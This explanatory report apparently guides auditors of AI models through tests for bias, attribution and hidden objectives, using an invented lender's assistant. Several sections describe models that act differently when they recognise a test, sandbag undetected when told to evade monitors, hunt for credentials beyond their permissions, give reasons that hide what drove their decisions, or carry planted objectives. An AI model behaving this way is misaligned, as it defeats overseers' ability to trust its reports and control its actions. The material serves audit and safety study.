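Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, measured both misses and false alarms. They trained eight models on data from a large clinical trial to predict death or disability after a stroke, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or made the predicted risk jump at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each.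 It could only send a model invented patients and see the predictions.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each flawed model always agreed, so there were only 24 independent results, which give a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. The one flaw it missed was the smallest of the planted reversals.

An ordinary script found all 24 flaws. The script had an advantage, because its programmers knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra had to devise its own search and supply the medical knowledge. But its instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so the study doesn't show how well it would find a kind nobody had mentioned. For the lender, this suggests writing a script for every flaw somebody can describe precisely and using the agent to look for the rest.

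Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60% failed a test they had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but was too small to pass, and 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. On the models without planted flaws, 21 of 24 runs still listed at least one problem. When Astra found a planted flaw, it listed that flaw first in 68 of 69 runs, so a reader who started at the top would usually have reached the serious problem quickly. The order didn't help when the model had no planted flaw, because the first item was often not a real problem.

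Some of what Astra reported was noise that the models had picked up from their training data. It listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, and only 11% held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of factors. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) had reported the same thing in simulated data, where Astra correctly measured small wiggles in the networks, but a reader who ignored their size could have mistaken them for discoveries. Training several networks on resampled versions of the same data didn't solve the problem, because they could all learn the same artefact.

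Whether noise counts as a fault depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. A lender's scoring model might give 41-year-olds slightly worse scores than 40-year-olds because of a chance pattern in old data. The model has learned nothing true about 41-year-olds, but they still get worse scores. The auditor should first confirm that the effect is in the model, then compare its size with a limit set beforehand.

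In the simulated study, access to the weights made no measurable difference. This result is hard to extend to language models, which accept any text. The clinical models had 25 inputs and the simulated ones at most 20, so a program could vary the inputs systematically.

### When the model recognises the test

Fixed questions and open-ended searches both rely on the model behaving in tests roughly as it would with customers. It may not do so if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

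The easiest way to measure how often a model notices it is being tested is to search its reasoning for remarks to that effect. In the OpenAI study of warnings from the previous section, six models made such remarks in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable cases from real use. They respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test cases than in the real ones. A model's guess about the test's purpose seemed to matter more than whether it noticed the test. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when its reasoning correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because it treated the warning as a trick. The researchers caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately.

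A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Researchers with white-box access look for internal activity that accompanies such recognition, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview. According to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), the internal measure suggested awareness in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. It detected awareness in 6.8% of individual turns, while the model's text revealed it in only 1.1%. However, the internal measure gave no clear signal in most of the turns where the text revealed awareness.

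Newer system cards mostly describe the problem as persisting or growing. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more verbalised awareness than in earlier models, and its card for Mythos 5 calls the rates "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic judged that the effects on behaviour appeared modest for Opus 4.8. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 card reports more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The companies use different tests and definitions, so a buyer can't use these statements to rank their models.

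**Making tests more realistic.** Auditors can remove clues that a scenario is a test when they come from careless construction, such as an implausible user or tool responses that contradict each other. Other clues are part of the test, because an auditor can't find out whether a model would misuse a confidential file without giving it one. For the second version of Petri, Anthropic rewrote many seeds and added a classifier that sends unrealistic messages back to the auditor model for rewriting. On Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate of evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. However, Anthropic developed them by looking at what the models wrote, and had no firm evidence about unspoken awareness. The more realistic scenarios also hid some temptations so well that models overlooked them, which could make a model look safer than it is.

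Real materials also make tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their score for how closely the transcripts resembled real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Perhaps the model's awareness of being tested had little effect on reward hacking, or the tests were still too artificial to reveal an effect. Meridian Labs' *Dish*, an add-on to Petri, goes further by running the target inside the software that developers use for coding agents.

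For the lender, the best realistic material is the archive of old web chats that the auditor is already replaying. The invented credit files also need checking for implausible details that would make them look like tests, such as a 24-year-old applicant with 30 years at the same employer. If the vendor lets the auditor see the model's reasoning, the auditor can report separately on the conversations in which the model mentions a test. A difference between those conversations and the rest wouldn't prove that awareness of the test caused it, because the conversations that look like tests may also be the hardest ones.

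Developers can suppress the internal activity associated with a model's awareness of being tested, then run the tests again. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that when Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts. Ordinary tests may therefore make the model look safer than it is. Another possibility is that suspecting a test may help the model recognise misuse, in which case suppressing that suspicion removes a safeguard that would have worked with real users.

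The lender can't run this experiment on a rented model, so its auditor should ask the vendor whether anyone has done it and what they found. The lender can also let branch staff use the assistant for their own real questions for two weeks before launch. The auditor then grades a random sample of those conversations with the usual rubric and compares the error rate with the rate on similar test questions.

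## Tracing an answer to parts of the input

An applicant who gets a "do not refer" note from the invented lender's assistant may ask which facts in her file produced it. The lender also needs to know, partly because credit law may require it to explain the decision. Error rates don't identify those facts, so the auditor has to use attribution, which means estimating how much each part of the input contributed to an answer.

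The assistant picks its words at random, so the auditor has to explain the chance of a "do not refer" note, not just one particular note. If this applicant's file got "do not refer" in 60% of runs, two runs of the unchanged file would disagree 48% of the time ($2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$). An auditor who changes the applicant's postcode, runs the file once and gets "refer" has therefore learned very little about the effect of the postcode.

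### Comparing files that differ in one fact

Counterfactual pairs need only black-box access. Running one pair many times can show whether a fact matters for one applicant. A test for unequal treatment has to show whether the fact matters in general, which can be done with many pairs.

Suppose the lender's auditor takes 500 files and sends each one twice, in separate sessions, with a name typical of group A and then a name typical of group B. The recommendation is the same in 460 pairs. In 28 of the other 40, only the group A name gets "do not refer", and in 12 only the group B name does. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses just those 40 pairs. If names made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to go either way. With $b=28$ and $c=12$, the test statistic is

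$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{16^2}{40} = 6.4$$

If names had no effect, a split this uneven would occur in only one or two of every 100 such tests (p ≈ 0.01). The net difference is 16 in 500, or 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 5.7.

This is good evidence that the names changed the assistant's recommendations on these files, but it doesn't show which applicants they affected. Some of the 40 pairs differ only because of random variation, and the auditor can estimate how many by running each file twice under the same name. Random differences should fall evenly on both groups, so they don't explain the 28–12 split, but they may explain many of the individual pairs. The test also doesn't show whether the lender broke the law or whether loan officers follow the notes.

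The test also does not show what the model inferred from the names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out that names suggest social class as well as race. They used 40 names, five for each combination of race and sex. If the lender's auditor used one name per group, the result might apply only to those two names.

If the auditor also tested sex, age, religion and postcode, they would have five chances of a false alarm. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.01. The unrounded p-value is 0.011, just above that threshold, so the auditor should run more pairs on fresh files and report both results.

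Published studies of this kind disagree. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues had seven models decide up to 2,500 invented loan applications. Five of the models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, without giving sex as a reason. Two favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about lending, hiring and medical triage to five mostly newer models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. The two studies used different files, and Vohra and Ravikiran switched off the models' reasoning where they could. The lender can't rely on either result and has to test its own product.

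Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the design of a test can matter as much as the names. When models ranked four candidates side by side, the one listed first gained 0.11 places, comparable to or larger than any demographic effect on that measure. In another part of the study, rewording the instructions seemed to reverse the racial difference, shifting it by 0.32. But the two groups of names had been attached to different applications, and the shift shrank to 0.01 when they compared the same ones.

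**Unnatural edits.** An edited file may stop making sense. If the auditor halves an applicant's income but doesn't change her tax payments, the assistant may recommend against her because the file looks fraudulent. Arcuschin and colleagues had one model write the edits and another check whether the edits changed anything besides the intended factor. The check removed 42% of the factors they had planned to test, but it missed some odd combinations, such as a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia. A loan officer should read a sample of the edited files before the auditor runs them.

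**Proxies.** Changing the name doesn't change the other details that tend to correlate with group membership. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) cites American zip codes, which correlate with race because of segregation. It proposes comparing people from different groups who are similar in the financial facts that should decide the outcome. The lender's auditor could do this with past applicants, matching them on income, debts and repayment history. The comparison would detect the effect of postcodes, but a financial difference that the files don't record could also produce a gap between the groups. The auditor needs both tests, because an assistant can ignore names and still treat one group worse based on its postcodes.

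Even a clean result may not survive a change of prompt. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft by two Bank of England staff writing in their own names, report no difference in approvals across 1,500 pairs of mortgage files with Black-associated and white-associated names. But a second model could then adjust the prompt until Black-named applicants did significantly worse, without ever asking for a biased decision. (The draft also reports traces of the names inside the model, a matter for the next section.)

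### Dividing the change between several facts

The applicant with the 60% chance of "do not refer" had a recent drop in income and lives in a postcode where many borrowers have missed payments. The auditor runs four versions of her file many times each. The chance of "do not refer" is 10% with neither fact, 30% with the income drop alone, 20% with the postcode alone and 60% with both.

The obvious method, removing one fact at a time, can count part of the facts' effect twice. Without the income drop, the chance falls from 0.60 to 0.20, so the drop seems to contribute 0.40. Without the postcode, it falls to 0.30, so the postcode seems to contribute 0.30. These add up to 0.70, but the two facts together raised the chance by only 0.50. Alone, the income drop adds 0.20 and the postcode adds 0.10. Having both adds another 0.20, which is counted twice because removing either fact eliminates it.

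The Shapley value, from game theory, counts it once. To calculate the value, the auditor adds the facts to the file one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each fact's contribution.

| Invented case | Income drop adds | Postcode adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income drop added first | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Postcode added first | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
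| Removing one fact at a time | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

For any number of facts, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, give the formula as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq X \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|X|-|S|-1)!}{|X|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $X$ is the full set of facts, and $v(S)$ is the chance of "do not refer" when only the facts in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in $S$ come before fact $i$.

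Removing one fact at a time can also miss a cause. If both a payslip and a covering letter mention the income drop, deleting either one may leave the answer unchanged, so both would score zero. Shapley values would divide the credit between them.

Still, splitting the extra 0.20 equally is a convention that corresponds to nothing in the model. The applicant could fairly object that the assistant would usually have overlooked her income drop if she lived elsewhere. The auditor should therefore report the four original chances beside the shares. Those chances are also directly relevant to a promise that postcodes don't affect recommendations, because changing only her postcode halves her chance of "do not refer".

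**The baseline.** The shares depend on what the auditor puts in place of a missing fact. The figures above replace her postcode with an ordinary one. If the auditor leaves the field blank instead, and the assistant treats incomplete files less favourably, the chance might be 0.25 with neither fact and 0.50 with the income drop alone, while the other two figures stay the same. The postcode's share would then fall from 0.20 to about 0.03, and a reader might conclude that the postcode hardly mattered. Naudot and colleagues use an empty prompt as their baseline, because a model responds even to that. For a lender, an ordinary applicant is a better baseline because it makes clear whom the applicant is being compared with.

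**Random variation.** The calculation adds each intermediate chance once and subtracts it once. Naudot and colleagues show that if the auditor measures it afresh each time, the two values may not cancel and the shares may not add up to the total. They fix this by storing each result and reusing it, which makes the sum correct but can't make a poor measurement more accurate. With 100 runs of each version of the applicant's file, the income drop's share would be 0.30 and the postcode's 0.20, each give or take about 0.08. The gap would be 0.10, give or take 0.12, so the auditor couldn't say which fact mattered more. With 400 runs of each, the margin on the gap would fall to 0.06.

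The amount of computation required also limits the method. Two facts need four versions of the file, ten need 1,024 and twenty need over a million. Naudot and colleagues describe a variant that needs less computation because it works through a few neighbouring facts at a time, but it doesn't guarantee that the shares add up or that equal contributors get equal shares. The lender's auditor would do better to group the file into five or six parts, such as income, debts and address, which needs at most 64 versions.

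### Finding the words that matter

Pairs and Shapley values require someone to choose the facts in advance. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes going through the prompt word by word. For each word, a program substitutes close synonyms and collects about 40 answers to the original prompt and 40 to each altered one. It converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the distance between the two sets of answers with the spread within each set. It then shuffles the answers between the sets several hundred times to see how often chance produces a gap that large.

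The auditor gets a copy of the prompt with the most influential words shaded. In one example, a model's legal advice was sensitive to the name of the accused. If the lender's auditor saw an applicant's surname shaded, they would know to run a paired test on names.

The shading can't replace the paired test. Replacing "dropped" with "fell" tests the wording, not the fact, and the shading doesn't show whether a word made the answer better or worse. Testing a 300-word application with three synonyms for each word would also take about 36,000 answers, and around 15 words would look significant by chance at the usual threshold.

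There is little evidence of how accurate the shading is, because Rauba and colleagues tried the method on examples without known right answers. In a medical example, they found no word with a significant effect and took this as confirmation that the model was stable, but a test with 40 answers per version could easily miss a small effect. The order of importance also varied between models. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both now old models, was 0.14.

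### Checking whether a cited document was used

When the assistant answers a borrower's question, it may cite a policy document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes a correct citation, where the source supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the model actually used the source. Suppose the assistant learned in training that lenders often charge 1% for early repayment, and the lender's fee schedule also lists 1%. If the assistant answered from memory and linked to the schedule, the citation would be correct but unfaithful. Nobody would notice the problem until the lender changed its fee and the assistant kept quoting 1%.

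In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test for this by editing the documents. They replace a value, such as a date, with a false one wherever it appears in the retrieved passages, then ask the question again. A model that gives the false value used the passages, while one that repeats the original relied on memory. In six open-weight models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims the test could classify came from memory. The four larger models attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of those claims.

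The usual automatic check, which tests whether a passage supports the claim, did no better than chance at identifying claims the model made from memory. Removing passages one at a time was not much better, scoring between 0.54 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The editing method has its own faults. Larger edits made models fall back on memory more often. For one model, the rate rose from 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years to 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. An early version of the method changed the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model detected the edit, giving the false value but also stating the one it remembered and disputing the source. The questions came from public sources such as Wikipedia, so the models had probably been trained on many of the answers.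 They are less likely to have been trained on one lender's fees.

The lender can use this method easily because it controls the policy folder. In the test copy, the auditor changes the early-repayment fee from 1% to 1.2% in every document, title and FAQ, and asks the relevant questions again. An answer of 1% means that the assistant relied on memory or that someone missed a copy of the old document, and either is useful to know before launch.

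### Token probabilities and gradients

If the vendor reveals token probabilities, auditors can use them to save queries here too. Tripathy and Buckmann restricted their models to two possible answers, approve or deny, and compared the scores for each. Auditors can see a shift in those scores even when the decision stays the same. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses the probabilities to score each token in a prompt by how much more likely it makes the model's answer.

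Token probabilities also help with citations. The best methods in the comparison by Abbas and colleagues compared the probabilities of the disputed token, such as a date, with and without the documents, and averaged about 0.79 on the same scale. The researchers still consider these methods too inaccurate to act on, because they measure whether the model could produce the fact without the documents, and a model that can do so may still take the fact from a document.

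Gradient methods require access to the model's weights. A gradient measures how fast the score for an answer changes when someone slightly alters the numbers that represent an input token. One calculation covers every token in the file, so the method takes far less computation than rerunning the model on thousands of edited versions. But it can miss a decisive fact. Suppose a court judgment for unpaid debt in an applicant's file has raised the probability of "do not refer" to 0.99. A slight alteration hardly changes the score, so the gradient is close to zero. A common remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

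Rauba and colleagues note that researchers developed gradient methods on images and tables of data, and have mostly demonstrated them on tasks with a fixed set of answers. These methods would therefore suit the "refer" notes better than the assistant's conversations with borrowers, if the vendor agreed to run them.

### Explanations that change with the wording

All of these methods explain the answer to one particular prompt. An auditor can run the applicant's file thousands of times and get very precise shares, then find that they change when the address moves to the top of the page. More runs with the original layout won't reveal this.

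Group results may change less than individual ones when the prompt changes. Vohra and Ravikiran tried two paraphrases of their hiring instructions and found no effect on the racial comparison once the applications matched. But Abbas and colleagues found that the share of claims from memory rose from 5.4% to 12.6% when they put four worked examples in the prompt instead of none, although they were asking the same question about the model.

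The lender's auditor can repeat the four-version test with several layouts and wordings of the applicant's file. If the income drop's share ranges from 0.25 to 0.35 and the postcode's from 0.15 to 0.25, the explanation is reasonably stable. If the postcode's share is larger than the income drop's in some layouts or wordings and smaller in others, the auditor can say that both facts contributed but shouldn't rank them.

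### The model's own reasons

The easiest explanation to get is the one the model writes itself. For example, it might write in the applicant's note, "Not referred because of a recent fall in income." *Position* (2026), a paper on the self-consistency of language models, describes testing such a reason by changing the factor given as decisive and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. Here the reason passes, because the chance of "do not refer" drops from 0.60 to 0.20 when her income is steady. But changing her postcode, which the note doesn't mention, also cuts the chance to 0.30.

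Models often leave influences like this out of their explanations. When Arcuschin and colleagues added a sentence about religion to loan applications, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of applications, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern for one applicant but decided that the other's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer who read either explanation alone would probably find it convincing.

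*Thought Branches* (2025) notes that models almost never mention ethnic or sex bias in their reasoning about job applicants. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes 2025 experiments in which researchers included the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. The models often invented a derivation that led to that answer and didn't mention the hint.

Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found this, along with a 2026 finding that models can keep writing long after their answer is fixed. If the assistant has to work out a repayment schedule over several steps, an error in the working probably explains an error in the result. A recommendation on whether to refer needs much less working, so the reasons in the note deserve less trust.

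A model may mention a fact without using it. In the Arcuschin study, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' demographics, sometimes only to call them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". That denial may be false, so an auditor has to change the demographics and check whether the model's answer changes.

Some researchers therefore distinguish faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its answer, from monitorable reasoning, which a reader can use to work out what the model did. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that a model's reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors.

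A new model can be harder to monitor than the one before it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. It has also seen no sign of the model hiding reasoning inside ordinary text.

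The results from ordinary conditions are more relevant to a lender. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which is sometimes empty or nearly empty. In one set of health questions, OpenAI inserted a cue that shifted the model's answers, and the reasoning contained what looked like an independent rationale. But in the same test, Astra acknowledged the cue in its final answers more often than its predecessor did. A buyer can't assume that the hidden reasoning always reveals more than the published answer.

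The lender's auditor can use the assistant's stated reasons to decide which facts to test, but the lender shouldn't pass those reasons on to applicants untested. The repeated runs support a more careful answer to this applicant. The assistant recommended against her file 60% of the time. It would have done so 20% of the time if her income had been steady, and 30% if she had lived in an ordinary postcode.

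## Tracing an answer to the model's internals and training data

The repeated runs show that the applicant's postcode raised her chance of a "do not refer" note, but they don't show how to fix the fault. Deleting the postcode from every file may not be enough, since an internal feature for "poor neighbourhood" could still respond to her street name. To find out, the lender's auditor has to examine the network's activity while it processes her file. The lender can't provide that access, so suppose the vendor lets the auditor work on its premises for two weeks.

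### Reading the network's activity

As the model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In a mid-sized open model, each list has about 4,000 numbers, and none is labeled with what it represents.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that someone trains on these lists. The auditor collects files from poor and prosperous areas, records the activations $h$ at the end of each file, and fits one weight for every number in the list:

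$$P(\text{poor area}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. With 4,000 weights and only 400 files, a probe can sort its own training files perfectly even if the labels were assigned at random, so the auditor should judge it only by its accuracy on new files. The auditor should also train a classifier on the words of the files alone. If the probe and the classifier are both right 90% of the time, the probe may only be detecting the address in the file.

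A probe shows that information is present in the network, but not whether the model uses it. The draft by two Bank of England staff, discussed in the previous section, reported traces of applicants' names inside a model whose approvals did not differ between the groups.

Someone has to choose a probe's concept in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns its own dictionary of patterns, often tens of thousands of them, and approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few:

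$$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_K d_K$$

Each $d$ is a pattern and each $f$ is its strength, which is zero for most patterns at any given token. A person or another model reads the passages where a pattern is strongest and gives the pattern a label, such as "poor neighbourhood".

### Changing the activity

To find out whether the model uses a feature, the auditor changes the feature's strength and runs the model again. Suppose the activations are only two numbers, (2, 1), and the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8). The feature's strength is $2\times0.6+1\times0.8=2$. The auditor can suppress the feature by subtracting twice its direction, which leaves (0.8, −0.6) and a strength of zero, or steer the model by adding some multiple of the direction. The later layers then run on the altered numbers, and the auditor measures how often the model recommends "do not refer".

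The auditor should try both suppressing and amplifying a feature, at several strengths. Anthropic learned this from an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had searched a computer's memory for credentials that nobody had given it. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching because the model continued the task by ordinary means. Amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model refused the task as unsafe. An auditor might have concluded that the feature causes such searches after trying only suppression, or that it prevents them after trying only amplification.

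### Following the chain back to the input and the training data

Circuit tracing connects features into a chain. In the applicant's file, the street name might activate "poor neighbourhood", which activates "missed payments", which raises the score for "do not refer". A program estimates how much each feature contributes to the next by multiplying its strength by the weight that connects them. If "poor neighbourhood" has a strength of 2 and the connecting weight is 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to "missed payments". If "missed payments" has a total strength of 0.8, three-quarters of that comes from "poor neighbourhood".

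The program drops the weakest links and draws the rest as an attribution graph. Anthropic experimented with such graphs in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Each graph covers one answer to one prompt, and usually describes a simplified copy of the network in which learned features replace some of the original parts. The auditor therefore has to test a link by suppressing the earlier feature in the real network and checking that the later one weakens. If a strong link runs from the street name, deleting the postcode won't fix the assistant.

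Training-data attribution estimates which training examples made an answer more likely. In a simple training step on example $z$, the developer moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, where $L$ is the error, $\nabla L$ is its gradient and $\eta$ is the size of the step. If $L(a)$ measures how unlikely the model finds answer $a$, that step changes it by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla L(a)\cdot\nabla L(z)$$

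An example whose gradient points the same way as the answer's therefore made the answer more likely. Influence functions, a more elaborate version of this method, also account for the rest of the training data. All these methods are approximations and can mislead when the data contains near-duplicates, since removing one copy may not change the answer.

The surest check is to retrain the model without the suspected examples, which only the vendor can do. Suppose the vendor removes 2,000 sample credit notes that mention neighbourhoods and repeats the last stage of training, and the postcode's effect on the applicant falls from 30 percentage points to 5. If removing 2,000 random examples left the effect near 30, that would be strong evidence that the credit notes caused most of it.

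Causes are harder to trace in real cases. Anthropic had some success tracing Mythos Preview's overly aggressive actions to later-stage training data that specifically reinforced them. But many of these behaviours were present before that stage, and Anthropic found it difficult to use more general mechanisms inside the network to explain the changes that training produced.

### What each kind of evidence supports

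These methods produce evidence of different strengths, and an auditor can arrange it as a ladder. The results below are invented.

| Evidence | Result for the "poor neighbourhood" feature | What the auditor may claim |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is active when the behaviour occurs | Active in 70% of files that got "do not refer" and 40% of the others | The two occur together in these files |
| The feature predicts the behaviour on new inputs | On 500 new files, predictions are right 74% of the time with the feature and 66% from the financial facts alone | The feature is a useful warning sign, but both may have another cause |
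| Changing the feature changes the behaviour | Suppressing it cuts the applicant's chance of "do not refer" from 60% to 35% | The answer depends on this activity, or on something else that the change disturbed |
| Changing unrelated features does not | Equal changes to 50 other features leave her chance between 55% and 65%, and the assistant still states fees correctly | The effect is specific to this feature, for this file and others that give the same result |

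The 50 comparison features should be about as active in her file as the suspected one. Suppressing an inactive feature changes nothing, so using inactive features for comparison would make the test too easy to pass.

Replacing her postcode with an ordinary one lowered her chance to 30%, and suppressing the feature lowered it to 35%, so most of the postcode's effect seems to pass through this feature. If suppression also lowers her chance when the postcode is blank and the street name remains, the lender has to remove or disguise more of the address.

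None of this evidence proves that the label is right. A feature labelled "poverty" can pass every test in the table and still respond to flat numbers instead.

### Testing credit decisions from the inside

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) tested whether steering could reveal dependence on gender or race that ordinary edits to the input had missed. They gave open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters four simulated tasks: judging credit risk, deciding criminal cases, admitting students and answering medical exam questions.

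For the credit task, they used 1,000 applicant profiles from a German dataset. The ordinary test changed the gender field in each profile. For the internal test, they set the field to "unknown". They derived a gender direction from sentences full of gender stereotypes, giving more weight to those that the model strongly associated with women or men. They removed any gender signal from each profile, then steered the model by 11 amounts, from strongly masculine to strongly feminine. The sensitivity score is the slope of a line through the resulting probabilities of a "bad" credit rating.

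They tried another outside test, which inserted first names that Americans give almost exclusively to girls or to boys. In the results below, a positive number means the model rated men as bad risks more often than women.

| Model | Gender field (points) | Strongly gendered names (points) | Steering (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Ministral | 1.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
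| Fin-Llama3, a finance model | −1.1 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

An auditor who changed only the gender field would have found almost no bias in Llama 3.1 and would have got the direction of the finance model's bias wrong. Steering showed that the models' answers depended on gender, and changing the names confirmed this using only the models' inputs and outputs. The choice of names mattered a lot, as Llama's gap shrank from 4.3 points to 1.3 when the researchers included every name with at least a 90% majority of one sex. The steering scores aren't in quite the same units as the other two columns, because the slope depends on how the researchers scaled the steering, so the directions are easier to compare than the sizes.

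The criminal cases also showed, less convincingly, dependence that the ordinary test had missed. The only evidence against each imaginary defendant was a sentence in either African American or mainstream white English. For Saul-7B, a legal model, switching the dialect changed the conviction rate by 2.9 points, while steering along a race direction gave a score of 19.7. A race direction from a different set of texts gave only 4.6. When the prompt stated the speaker's race, the model convicted Black speakers 14.7 points less often. The researchers suggest that the models associate some sentences with a different group than the dataset does. Without an outside check like the names, it is hard to tell which figure, if any, describes the risk to a real defendant.

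Both methods found little bias in most models on admissions and medical questions, which is some evidence that steering doesn't find bias everywhere. In the credit task, steering also left the influence of other facts almost unchanged. For example, credit history's share of the variation in ratings moved by no more than 0.01, while adding names moved some facts' shares by up to 0.07. Steering equally strongly along unrelated directions would have been a more direct test.

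### Finding planted objectives

An auditor who builds a new dictionary for every model has to label each one from scratch. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) proposes building one dictionary from several models and reusing it. Wu and Che trained theirs on four open models, then fitted a formula that translates its features into the activations of a fifth. The auditor looks for peculiarities of the new model in a second, smaller dictionary, which describes whatever the translation fails to reconstruct.

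To test this, Wu and Che planted three objectives in each of two target models, Mistral and Qwen, leaving the target out of the shared dictionary each time. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert brand, defend the epicycles of Ptolemy's ancient astronomy, and slip in advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the features in the second dictionary by how much more active they were in conversations that showed the objective than in harmless ones. A feature related to the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three for each target model.

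They then steered the model against the six highest-ranked features in each of the six combinations of objective and target. On average, the planted behaviour fell from 100% of relevant answers to 59% at a steering strength of 14, 5% at 15 and zero at 16. Changing the activations only while the model processed the prompt had no effect, even at a strength of 64.

This is good evidence that the method can locate the mechanism behind a known behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that the method would discover an unknown behaviour, because every relevant answer in the conversations used for the ranking already showed the planted objective, and anyone who read a few of them would have noticed the dessert. The harmless conversations are also a limited control because they never contained the planted behaviour, so a rate that stayed at zero couldn't reveal damage to other abilities. Wu and Che warn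 that suppression can make answers generic, and they call it a diagnosis rather than a finished repair.

The reusable dictionary was compared with two other kinds of dictionary only on Mistral. With an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the best relevant feature ranked 12th on average, and with a dictionary built from a pair of models it ranked 9th. An auditor willing to read 20 features would probably have found the objective with any of the three. For each new target, the reusable dictionary needs about 53,000 tokens and 360 conversations, while either alternative needs 400 million tokens. Building the reusable dictionary took another 150 million tokens, but the total is lower even for the first target, and later targets don't require building it again.

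Wu and Che also found a group of features in Qwen 2.5 that they hadn't planted, which concerned emergency powers, media suspensions, and law and order. Suppressing them cut Qwen's refusals on one set of political prompts from 100% to 64%, and its law-and-order framing on another from 100% to 42%. Answers to 100 questions about subjects such as mathematics and recipes were essentially unaffected. The features were unusual compared with those of four Western-trained models, but that doesn't make them faults. The search can also miss faults that the models share, which matters more to a lender. If all four reference models treat poor neighbourhoods as bad risks, that feature becomes part of the shared dictionary, and the search for unusual features won't flag it.

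### What developers have learned from their own models

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* already included work on probing and suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. The company used methods based on model internals more widely in 2026, and its system cards give some idea of what difference these methods made.

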